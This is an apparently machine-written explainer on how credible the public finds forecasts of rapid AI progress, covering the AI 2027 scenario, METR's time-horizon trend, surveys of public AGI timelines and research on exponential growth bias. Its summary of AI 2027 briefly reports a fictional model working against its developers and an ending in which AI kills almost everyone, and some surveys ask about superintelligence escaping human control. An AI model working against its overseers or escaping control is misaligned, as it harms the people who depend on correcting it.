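# Public credibility of rapid AI progress forecasts and its effect on policy

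## Forecasts of rapid AI progress and the steps between belief and policy

A rapid-progress forecast is a prediction that AI will match or surpass skilled people at most mental work within a few years. Heads of AI companies, researchers at nonprofits and independent forecasters make such predictions. If the forecasts are right, governments have very little time to prepare for large changes in jobs and military power, and perhaps for AI systems that humans cannot control. Most people who hear the forecasts have no technical training and no easy way to check them. Whether these people believe the forecasts is a separate question from whether their belief changes what governments do.

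Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most non-physical work at least as well as skilled people. Definitions vary a lot between surveys and companies, so two people who give different dates for AGI may not disagree. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, and people with "short timelines" expect it soon.

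Forecasts of rapid AI progress reach the public mainly as scenarios (stories with dated events), trend lines extended into the future, and dates that company leaders predict.

### A story with dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario of how superintelligence might arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked as a researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the group's material to make it engaging.

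The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that aims its models at AI research itself. The authors track the effect with a multiplier. At 1.5, a week of work with AI help yields the progress in algorithms that would otherwise take a week and a half. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 by June and about 50 by September, because each generation of models does more of the work of building the next. (Overall progress speeds up less than that. Roughly half of it comes from adding computing power, which keeps growing at its normal pace, so a multiplier of 10 makes for about a fivefold speed-up in total.) The milestones fall close together:

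| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's job in AI research, faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all the mental work of AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

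In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027. In October, a whistleblower gives the New York Times a memo in which OpenBrain researchers argue that the newest model may be working against them. The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, the company and the government race on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the other, they slow down and humans stay in control.

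The title *AI 2027* suggests more certainty than its authors had. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their medians (the dates by which they thought arrival as likely as not) were later. Such a gap is normal when a process can stall in several ways. A follow-up post, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, gives the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance. Each is unlikely, so a most-likely story would include none of them, but if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

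The forecasters have also moved their dates in both directions. In July 2025 they made their median for the superhuman coder a year and a half later. By April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that an AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for engineering. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that all of them now expected the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The biggest influence on them was an estimate from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. The forecasters calculated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold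 speed-up. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% in even their most aggressive model.

A member of the public who followed these forecasts would have heard "probably 2027", then "later", then "2027" again. A forecaster would see these changes as ordinary updating on evidence, but a casual listener could reasonably take them for guesswork.

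### A trend line

METR also produces the trend that Kokotajlo and colleagues consider the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the underlying measure, which rates a model by how long a human expert would need for the tasks it can complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (For the rest it uses estimates.) Each AI agent then makes six attempts at every task. Success gets rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline. With $t$ for the human time and $h$ for the 50% time horizon, a curve of this kind has the form

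$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where $p$ is the agent's chance of success and $b$ sets how steeply it falls. At $t = h$ the chance is exactly one half. Asking for 80% success gives a shorter horizon, $h/4^{1/b}$; if $b$ were 1, that would be a quarter of the 50% figure.

People easily misread this number. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take humans, not how long an AI works alone, and agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. It also doesn't mean that the AI can do everything a person can do in two hours. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents do worse on messier work. The human times are those of a capable newcomer, not of someone who already knows the project.

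If the horizon doubles every $d$ days, it multiplies by $2^{n/d}$ over $n$ days. METR originally estimated a doubling time of about seven months. It extended that trend to predict that in under five years agents would complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR's revision with more long tasks, gives a similar doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024.

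The forecast depends heavily on which of those doubling times one extends. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes (confidence interval 170 to 729). Five doublings would bring that to about 170 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. This would take two years and eight months at 196 days per doubling, or under fifteen months at 89 days. *AI 2027* assumed that the doublings would keep getting quicker, in which case AI could, by March 2027, succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that would take a skilled person years.

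Researchers disagree about how much METR's trend line can support. METR treats the human time for each task as known, although it is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included that uncertainty in the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the jump from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than the jump from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Both jumps are tenfold, so equal steps up the chart do not represent equal amounts of progress.

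METR has also had trouble finding tasks long enough. By May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update includes far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the results useful.

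*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The original *AI 2027* curve was more than 110 times either. Some of this gap is to be expected from METR's own caveats, since real work is messier than test tasks. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, which is more damaging to them if it holds up.

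### A leader's date

Company leaders give much less of the reasoning behind their dates. *AI 2027*, for example, opens by noting that the CEOs of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei) had all predicted AGI within five years, which from April 2025 means by about spring 2030. Altman had also spoken of aiming for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word".

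Listeners cannot check such a forecast by recomputing a trend, so they have to judge the speaker, who has seen models that the public has not and who also raises money based on what those models may become. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected readers to dismiss such talk as hype, and called doing so "a grave mistake".

These forecasts are less independent than they look. *AI 2027* drew on METR's trend and cited the CEOs, and its dates changed in November 2026 largely because of a METR report about one company. Someone who has read *AI 2027*, seen METR's chart and heard a CEO's forecast has therefore not encountered three separate pieces of evidence.

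### From hearing a forecast to official action

For a forecast to change policy through public opinion, several steps must follow one another. People first hear the forecast and judge how likely it is to be right. That judgement is the forecast's credibility, which is separate from whether they like the forecaster. They must also worry about the outcome (concern). They may then give the issue weight when they vote or when a pollster asks them to name the country's main problems (salience). The last step is policy uptake, which means official action that relies on the forecast, such as a law, a budget, a new agency or a negotiation, but not a minister's mention of AGI in a speech.

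Any of these links can fail while the others hold. A teacher who thinks superintelligence is fifty years off, if it comes at all, may still be very concerned about it and want strict rules now, much as people want rules for nuclear waste that will outlast them. Her brother may be convinced that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 and look forward to it. Neither of them may consider AI when choosing between two candidates who disagree about housing.

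The gap between concern and salience can be especially wide. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, predicted that only 4% of people would name AI in Gallup's "most important problem" poll in 2027, even with AI capable of advanced hacking by then. It compared AI to climate change, which many people worry about but just 1% had named the month before. In the scenario, the share naming AI reaches 20%, but only in October 2027, after the whistleblower's leak.

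Officials can also learn about forecasts directly, from public reports and company briefings. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the President and his advisers see an early version of OpenBrain's strongest model months before voters learn how much progress the company has made.

### The claim that disbelief slows governments, and its rival

People more often assume than argue that public disbelief makes governments slow to act. The scenario *AI 2027* comes close to arguing it. In its entry for May 2027, most academics, politicians, government employees and journalists still underestimate the pace of progress, partly because few have access to the newest systems and partly because superintelligence "sounds like science fiction". The government focuses on security for the time being. After a leak in October causes a massive public backlash, Congress issues subpoenas and the White House sets up a committee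 to oversee the leading AI company.

In the May entry of AI 2027, the doubters are officials and opinion-formers, not voters. The public is hostile to AI well before the leak (in July, 25% approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove), and the White House responds with job training and unemployment insurance while it concentrates on beating China. By then, the President's circle already thinks AGI is imminent. So even in this scenario, this belief leads to action but not much restraint. Max Harms, a mostly sympathetic critic whose views the AI Futures Project summarizes, was more pessimistic about the public and thought people would not take AI seriously even after seeing very advanced models.

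Public belief in forecasts of rapid AI progress affects policy only if people who find the forecasts credible want more from their government than people who don't, and officials respond to what they want. Both conditions can be tested.

The rival claim is that governments already give these forecasts too much weight. Anton Leicht, another critic whom the AI Futures Project quotes, wrote that big technology companies and governments are "taking a gamble on AI predictions", the companies by investing and the governments by providing regulatory support. Leicht argues that the investments need more justification as they grow, but he does not call the gamble a mistake.

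Naam's figures would supply the missing step, though its size depends on whether the gap between forecast and actual progress is widening. A 33-fold overestimate is about five doublings, which at METR's various doubling rates is a delay of fifteen months to three years. A government that prepared for the forecast date would have been only slightly early. If Naam is also right that the gap is widening, the delay could grow beyond three years, and officials who relied on the forecasts would have done worse than voters who ignored them.

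## When the public expects human-level AI and superintelligence

In several surveys, most people do not think of human-level AI as distant or impossible, as they would have to for public disbelief to hold governments back. When pollsters have asked Americans when it will arrive, about half have named a date only a few years away.

### Surveys in which people give near dates

According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 49% of US adults expected expert-level AI within two years, and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. The institute is a nonprofit that led a call in 2023 for a pause in AI development. Its pollsters interviewed 2,000 people in late September and early October 2025, so about half the sample expected expert-level AI by autumn 2027 and superhuman AI by autumn 2030. Those dates are not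 far from the forecasts at the time of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*.

The pollster's full report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), is a little more cautious. It puts superhuman AI on a "much longer" timeline than expert-level AI, while the institute called it "slightly farther off". The answer options also included "Already exists", so some of the 49% may have been describing what they thought already existed rather than making a forecast.

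Americans had given even nearer dates in 2023. That year, the Sentience Institute, a research group, surveyed 1,099 US adults in a one-off supplement to its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey series. The median estimates were two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. At the end of 2023, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put AGI about nine years away.

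This pattern is older than ChatGPT. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *High-level machine intelligence*, asked 2,000 Americans how likely it was that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. To compare the public with AI researchers, they fitted a probability curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The public's average curve reaches 50% in 2026, compared with 2061 for AI researchers surveyed in 2016.

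The researchers had answered a stricter question, about machines better than all humans at all tasks. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this difference explained a 35-year gap, partly because the public had given similar forecasts in an earlier pilot that used another definition (the intelligence of "an average human being").

With 2026 almost over, the public's date looks too early, at least if the definition includes physical work. But experts' forecasts have been moving closer to the public's. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that AI researchers' median forecast was 2060 in a 2022 survey and 2047 in a similar 2023 survey.

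A poll by the research firm Public First found later expected dates. In that poll, 55% of Americans thought AI would reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% the year before.

### Surveys that point the other way

The best evidence that the public expects slower progress comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

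Two of the questions used METR's time horizon at 80% success, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Another used the Technological Richter Scale, on which the statistician Nate Silver ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

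| Group | Median forecast for the horizon at the end of 2026 | Median year for a horizon of eight hours | Mean expected impact by 2040, asked in mid-2025 | The same, asked in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The public started with the lowest estimate of AI's impact and barely raised it over those nine months. The superforecasters raised theirs by more than five times as much.

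The public's two answers about the time horizon are hard to reconcile. An increase from 1.5 hours in April to 3 hours in December is one doubling in about eight months. Reaching eight hours takes another $\log_2(8/3) \approx 1.4$ doublings, which at the same pace would happen around the end of 2027, but the public's answer was 2037. Exponential growth bias (picturing a quantity that keeps doubling as if it grew by equal steps) can't explain an answer that late, because even if the horizon grew by only 1.5 hours every eight months, it would pass eight hours in the spring of 2029.

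The experts' 2030 is also later than a straight line through their own short-term forecast, and only the superforecasters' date keeps up with one. Some respondents may have expected progress to stall, and the two medians need not come from the same person. Still, the near agreement about 2026 suggests that the public can follow a trend for a few months when the starting point is close by. (Even that forecast was too low. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.)

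Swedes were more sceptical, but they were asked about a stronger claim. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey conducted between June and October 2024. About a quarter of the 4,046 randomly selected adults took part. Of those who answered, 72% said that AI would not lead to computers or robots able to do all types of jobs as well as humans, and two-thirds ruled out superintelligent machines beyond human control. But 83% expected AI to bring major medical breakthroughs, and 57% expected these within ten years, so they were not sceptical of AI in general.

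The Swedish respondents' doubts are mostly about whether human-level AI will ever arrive. Of the minority who thought machines would ever match humans at all jobs, nearly half expected it within ten years. The study's abstract describes AGI as "projected beyond 20 years", which is misleading because only 5% of respondents chose that answer.

Fors Connolly and colleagues also sorted people by their patterns of answers into three groups: optimists (47%), ambivalents (42%) and skeptics (11%). They based the groups on hopes and fears about five outcomes and left out the question about human-level AI, so the 11% is not the share of Swedes who reject forecasts of advanced AI. The skeptics expect little from AI, good or bad. Only 11% of the optimists expected superintelligence to escape human control, compared with 65% of the ambivalents, so many optimists are also skeptical about superintelligence,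 at least of the dangerous kind.

Americans can sound just as doubtful. Yahoo/YouGov polled 1,770 US adults about three weeks after the Future of Life Institute's poll. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports that 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence".

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that pollsters have rarely repeated the same question for years, and names YouGov's question about robot intelligence as one of the few exceptions. YouGov has put it to about a thousand US adults twice a year since 2021. Our World in Data's *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (2026) lists the possible answers: most robots are already more intelligent than humans, robots will be able to become more intelligent, they never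 will, "none of these", and "don't know".

Few Britons rule out robots overtaking humans. In one YouGov poll, 21% said robots had already done so, 38% said they would in time and 20% said they never would. The YouGov figures in TruePublica's *How intelligent do Brits think robots are* (2023) are similar, with 50% expecting robots to become more intelligent and 19% saying the opposite. The question about robots has no dates, so the answers don't show whether people find near-term dates implausible.

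### Why the answers conflict

The sharpest contradiction is between two surveys from the same institute. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked people to divide 100% probability among them. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title (2026), the public's combined probability for moderate or rapid progress is 59%, close to the figures for economists (61%) and AI experts (62%) and above that for superforecasters (55%).

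In the winter of 2025–26, one group of Americans thought it more likely than not that AI would handle five-day programming jobs by 2030. A few months later, another group expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks in 2037. Each scenario bundled many abilities, and respondents chose the best overall match, so they didn't have to accept every detail. Even so, a real difference in beliefs about programming is unlikely to explain why the shorter tasks got a much later date.

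The descriptions of AI that respondents read beforehand could have led them to give earlier dates. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's poll read that several companies were working on expert-level AI, and that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow "within months or even weeks". Few respondents accepted that it would follow so quickly, according to Bryson Gillette. The AIMS surveys supplied no definitions, yet their respondents gave dates at least as early. People evidently say that advanced AI is coming soon even without a leading description.

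A demanding definition can make forecast dates much later. Fors Connolly and colleagues suspected that the phrase "all types of jobs" had made their respondents more sceptical, because similar wording has that effect on experts. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. These are nearly the same achievement, but the wording moved the date by 69 years. If AI researchers' answers depend that much on phrasing, a Swedish questionnaire about robots doing every job and an American one about "expert-level AI" may hardly be comparable.

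**The form of the answer.** People who have to give numbers might think harder than people who tick a box, and so give later dates. The evidence is mostly against this. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents gave numerical probabilities and were far ahead of the experts. Karger and colleagues also asked for numbers, and the public put 18.1% on rapid progress by 2030, compared with 14.0% for economists and 12.6% for superforecasters. (In LEAP's first results, the average expert gave a similar scenario 23%, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* notes, though critics disputed how the institute had presented that figure.)

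*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a more direct test of question format, using forecasts of when AI will have subjective experiences. Some people gave probabilities for fixed years, and others gave years for fixed probabilities. The format made no significant difference, and neither did being an AI researcher. The median year for a 50% chance was 2050 among both researchers and other respondents. Simply asking "when?" may still produce different answers from either format. AIMS respondents in 2023 put sentient AI only five years away, although their question was worded differently.

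Where "never" appeared among the answers probably matters more. The Swedish respondents first had to say whether AI would or would not lead to each outcome, and only those who said it would were asked for a date. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, "Never" was one of eight options, most of them periods of time. A Swedish respondent with a vague doubt could say no without much thought, while an American had to pass over six other answers to reach "Never". The definitions, countries and years also differed, so the published results aren't enough to tell how much of the gap comes from this.

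**Vague and measurable milestones.** The two surveys from the Forecasting Research Institute both asked the public for numbers and compared the answers with those of experts and superforecasters. The public came out slightly ahead of superforecasters in one survey and nine years behind them in the other. The institute and the use of numbers don't explain this, since the surveys had both in common. The most obvious difference is the milestone. Someone who has never written software can easily picture a robot that does the dishes, but "eight hours at 80% success" means little to them.

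LEAP's experts seem to expect AGI later than the public does. Their median year was 2050 for a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work of every mainly non-physical occupation. That is a higher bar than the Future of Life Institute's "expert-level AI", but the difference in definitions probably doesn't explain all of the gap of more than twenty years. The public may therefore expect AGI earlier than experts do but expect AI to complete day-long programming tasks later, even though AGI would have to be able to do those tasks.

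People can also apply a vague term to AI they have already seen. In YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*, from July 2026, 45% of Americans said AI was better at thinking than Kamala Harris, and 22% said it was worse. Someone who gave the first answer might well say that human-level AI has arrived, but mean something very different from what forecasters mean.

**Samples and sponsors.** The Future of Life Institute and the Sentience Institute both worry about advanced AI, and respondents to both their surveys gave near dates. The Yahoo/YouGov poll, conducted for a news outlet, found a majority doubtful in the same month that the Future of Life Institute published its results. The sponsors could explain this difference, but the questions were so different that their wording would explain it equally well. Results can also depend on where respondents are recruited. In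 the Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024*, answers to some of the same questions differed significantly between people recruited through two survey companies. The public sample in Karger and colleagues' study was particularly unusual. It consisted of 401 people recruited online, who received $30 or $40 for a survey that took eight hours on average. They had far more time to think than most poll respondents, and presumably more interest in the subject.

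Many respondents may have had no date in mind until someone asked. AIMS respondents put AGI three years before human-level AI, although experts use the two terms for much the same thing. More Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence (34%) than expected machines that could do every job as well as a human (28%). Most Americans in the Yahoo/YouGov poll thought AI would never surpass human intelligence, yet Android Central based its headline about AI destroying humanity on the same poll. None of these pairs of answers is strictly contradictory, but people who had thought the matter through would be unlikely to give all of them.

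Unsettled opinions could also explain some of the early numerical forecasts. A respondent with no idea when machines will outperform people might put the chance within ten years at about 50%, and would then have to give higher figures for twenty and fifty years. A curve fitted to her answers would show even odds in about ten years, even though she had no date in mind. Zhang and Dafoe's medians of 54%, 70% and 88% closely resemble this pattern. Karger and colleagues' three scenarios may have had a similar problem, since a person with no view might give each a one-third chance, which would raise the average for rapid progress.

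Asking people how sure they are doesn't seem to help. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, median confidence in their own forecasts, on a 100-point scale, was 52 for the public and 51 for AI researchers. Public First's steady results don't prove much either, because a total can stay at 55% while many people change their minds.

The surveys show that people sometimes predict near dates even without a leading definition, and that asking for a number does not reliably produce late dates. The choice of milestone clearly affects the answers. But the surveys cannot separate this effect from the effect of having no settled view, because people without one are those a change of milestone would sway. A researcher could separate the two effects by giving random halves of one sample different milestones, then asking everyone again a month later.

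Until someone does, the 49% figures are weak evidence that people find rapid-progress forecasts credible. They show that few people immediately reject a near date. But a person can tick "1-2 years" in a few seconds without being willing to plan around that answer or accept a forecaster's argument for it.

### Differences by technical knowledge, education and age

People without technical training are not consistently more sceptical that human-level AI will arrive soon. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, the 1,805 respondents without a computer science or engineering degree gave a median 54% chance that it would arrive by 2028, and the 195 with one gave 50%. The difference was larger for 2068, with medians of 88% and 73%.

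The Future of Life Institute's poll measured knowledge in two ways. Respondents rated their own, and they also answered 16 questions about what AI can already do. The results diverge at the top, as these shares of people who thought companies would develop each kind of AI show:

| Group | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low test score | 59% | 54% |
| Moderate test score | 74% | 66% |
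| High test score | 86% | 77% |
| Says they have no AI knowledge | 65% | 57% |
| Says they have a basic understanding | 76% | 70% |
| Says they have working knowledge | 78% | 70% |
| Says they have advanced or expert knowledge | 71% | 59% |

Belief that companies would develop superhuman AI rose with scores on the knowledge test across the whole range. As self-rated knowledge increased, belief rose and then fell, and over a third of the self-described experts thought that something would prevent superhuman AI. The test result may be partly circular, because people who underrate today's AI lose points on the test and will naturally expect less of future systems too. Respondents were asked whether companies would develop such AI, not when.

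The Swedish results on self-rated knowledge concern different things, although they seem to point in opposite directions. People who rated their AI knowledge as good had 2.8 times the odds of being optimists rather than skeptics, so they were less likely to think that AI would change little. The other result covers only the third or so of respondents who expected uncontrollable superintelligence and gave a date for it. Among them, people with more self-rated knowledge gave slightly later dates, with a correlation of 0.14, or about 2% of the variation. This was the only significant link between knowledge and dates among six outcomes, and with six independent tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce at least one such link about a quarter of the time. For machines that can do every job, the correlation was practically zero.

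Formal education was not significantly related to any of the dates that Swedish respondents gave. In the American poll, 80% of people with a college education and 72% of those without one thought that companies would develop expert-level AI, a smaller gap than the one between people with high and low test scores.

Age has no consistent effect either. Among Swedes who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, older people tended to expect it sooner (correlation −0.19), and 79% of Americans over 55 thought expert-level AI was coming, against 72% of younger adults. In Britain, by contrast, YouGov found that 26% of young people thought robots were already more intelligent than humans, compared with 18% of those aged 55 and over.

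## Why people misjudge fast growth

Members of the public in the LEAP survey expected AI to manage three-hour tasks by the end of 2026, but eight-hour tasks only by 2037. One possible reason for the late second date is exponential growth bias, the tendency to picture repeated doubling as growth by equal amounts. Psychologists were studying this error by the 1970s. During the coronavirus pandemic, they could test whether correcting it changes what people want from their governments.

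### Doublings and equal steps

If a quantity starts at $N_0$ and doubles every $d$ days, then after $t$ days it is

$$N(t) = N_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

Someone who assumes linear growth adds $N_0$ every doubling time of $d$ days, and so predicts $N_0(1 + t/d)$ after $t$ days. This matches exponential growth after one doubling time. After ten, the quantity is 1,024 times its starting size, but the linear prediction is only 11 times. The bias therefore matters little in short forecasts but causes very large errors in long ones.

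*Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) retells the legend of the inventor of chess, who asked his ruler for a reward of one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The ruler thought this modest, but the full board needs $2^{64} - 1$ grains, far more than today's world harvest.

Most people's answers lie somewhere between a straight line and the true curve, and economists and psychologists have proposed formulas for where. With $r$ as the growth rate per day, the true value is $N_0(1+r)^t$. Wagenaar and Sagaria, who published one of the first experiments in 1975, modelled people as shrinking the exponent, so that they imagine exponential growth but too little of it. (Their formula also allows for too high a starting value.) Levy and Tasoff instead blended the curve with a straight line:

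$$b(t) = w N_0 (1+r)^t + (1-w) N_0 (1 + rt)$$

A person with $w = 1$ gets the right answer, while a person with $w = 0$ assumes growth happens in equal steps. These formulas are meant to predict people's answers, not to describe how they think.

The early experiments used pollution figures, abstract series of numbers and duckweed spreading over a pond. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) summarizes the results. The bias persists even when researchers pay for correct answers, and people who are good at mathematics show it too. People who know least about exponential growth are often especially confident in their forecasts. Experience may help a little. After Israel's hyperinflation in the early 1980s, people there were more receptive to information that corrected the bias.

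### The pandemic experiments

Lammers and colleagues ran three online experiments with Americans in the second half of March 2020, when US coronavirus cases were doubling about every three days. In the first, participants guessed the total number of cases on each of the past five days. Their average guesses rose in nearly a straight line and were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Participants underestimated the growth over the five days by 45.7%, and conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

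The second experiment tested a correction. Half the participants first read a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly assume a steady pace, with an explanation that cases kept doubling every three days. These participants' guesses curved upwards more, and they supported social distancing more strongly (p = 0.019).

In the third study, all participants read the current number of cases and the doubling time, then forecast the number 15 days ahead. Half forecast the final figure directly, and half worked up to it in three-day steps. Those who used the steps made forecasts that were 173% higher, and they supported distancing and a lockdown more strongly (p = 0.024). A further analysis suggested that the higher forecasts accounted for the extra support. The p-values indicate that chance alone would rarely produce such differences in support, but they don't measure how large the differences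 were.

Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021) found a narrower effect on opinion in a German replication, *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, which gave 124 students a similar task in November 2020. Students who worked in steps gave forecasts 142% higher on average and approved more of limits on social contact. They were not significantly more in favour of closing restaurants, requiring masks or moving some teaching online, although a sample this small could easily miss a modest effect. Jäckle and Ettensperger also reanalysed the American data and suspected that 10–15% of those participants had answered carelessly or at random, which would have pushed the average estimates up.

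The German task also shows that extrapolating a trend correctly can still produce a wrong prediction. Students read that the United States had 25,000 confirmed infections on March 22, 2020 and 50,000 on March 25, and they had to estimate the number on April 9. Five more doublings would have made 1.6 million, but the spread slowed, and the country had fewer than half a million confirmed cases that day. A student who underestimated the effect of the doublings could therefore have come closer to the actual number than one who calculated it correctly.

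### Doubling times mislead less than growth rates

How growth is described makes a large difference to how well people judge it. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, asked 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering, to estimate without calculators how infections would grow in a country that had 974. Some read that infections grew by 26% a day and others that they doubled every three days, which is the same speed. Some estimated how many people would be infected in 30 days, and others how long it would take to reach a million infections.

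| Question and correct answer | Told "26% a day" | Told "doubles every 3 days" |
|---|---|---|
| Infections after 30 days (about 1 million) | Median 15,000; 90% underestimated the growth | Median 256,000; 67% underestimated it |
| Time until 1 million infections (30 days) | Median 30 days; 42% underestimated the growth | Median 30 days; 21% underestimated it |

Going from 974 to a million takes ten doublings. The median student accounted for about four when given a daily percentage and eight when given a doubling time. Students who had to name a date did even better.

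Students underestimated growth even when they knew that people tend to do so. Among the students who had to estimate numbers of infections, 83% of those given a percentage and 91% of those given a doubling time thought that most other participants had answered too low, but most of them had also answered too low.

The students were even worse at judging the benefit of slowing the growth. They read that hand-washing and distancing would lengthen the doubling time from three days to eight. This would prevent about 985,000 infections within 30 days, but the median estimates were 8,600 for students given percentages and 82,000 for those given doubling times. Many students' answers were lower than the difference between their own forecasts with and without the measures. But when asked how much time the measures would gain, students given doubling times had a median answer of 50 days, which was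 exactly right.

(For anyone who has only a percentage, Schonger and Sele recommend dividing 72 by it to get a rough doubling time. At 9% a day, that gives eight days.)

### Linear and logarithmic graphs

Forecasters often show growth on a graph, and the scale they choose changes how it looks. On a linear axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts, so steady doubling looks flat at first and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so steady doubling is a straight line.

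Earlier studies disagreed about whether linear or logarithmic graphs mislead people more. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, suspected that this was because the studies had set different tasks. They showed invented coronavirus curves for three countries to 95 Lithuanian students, half of whom studied languages and half computer science. With the linear graph, 86% could read off the number of cases on a given day, compared with 42% with the logarithmic one. But 96% of those with the logarithmic graph correctly predicted which of two countries' paths a third would follow, compared with 60% of those with the linear one. Students underestimated future case numbers from the linear graph and overestimated them from the logarithmic one.

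The computer scientists did no better than the language students at first, though they learned more from a short lesson on the graphs. The results suggest that a logarithmic axis on a chart of AI progress makes it easier to see where the trend is heading but harder to see how much the latest model has gained, and a newspaper reader probably wants to know both.

### When AI will manage an eight-hour task

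METR's time horizon at 80% success was about 1.5 hours in April 2026. Reaching eight hours takes $\log_2(8/1.5) \approx 2.4$ doublings. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) gives a doubling time of seven months for the 50% horizon. METR's more recent figure is a little over four months, and METR describes the trends at 50% and 80% as very similar.

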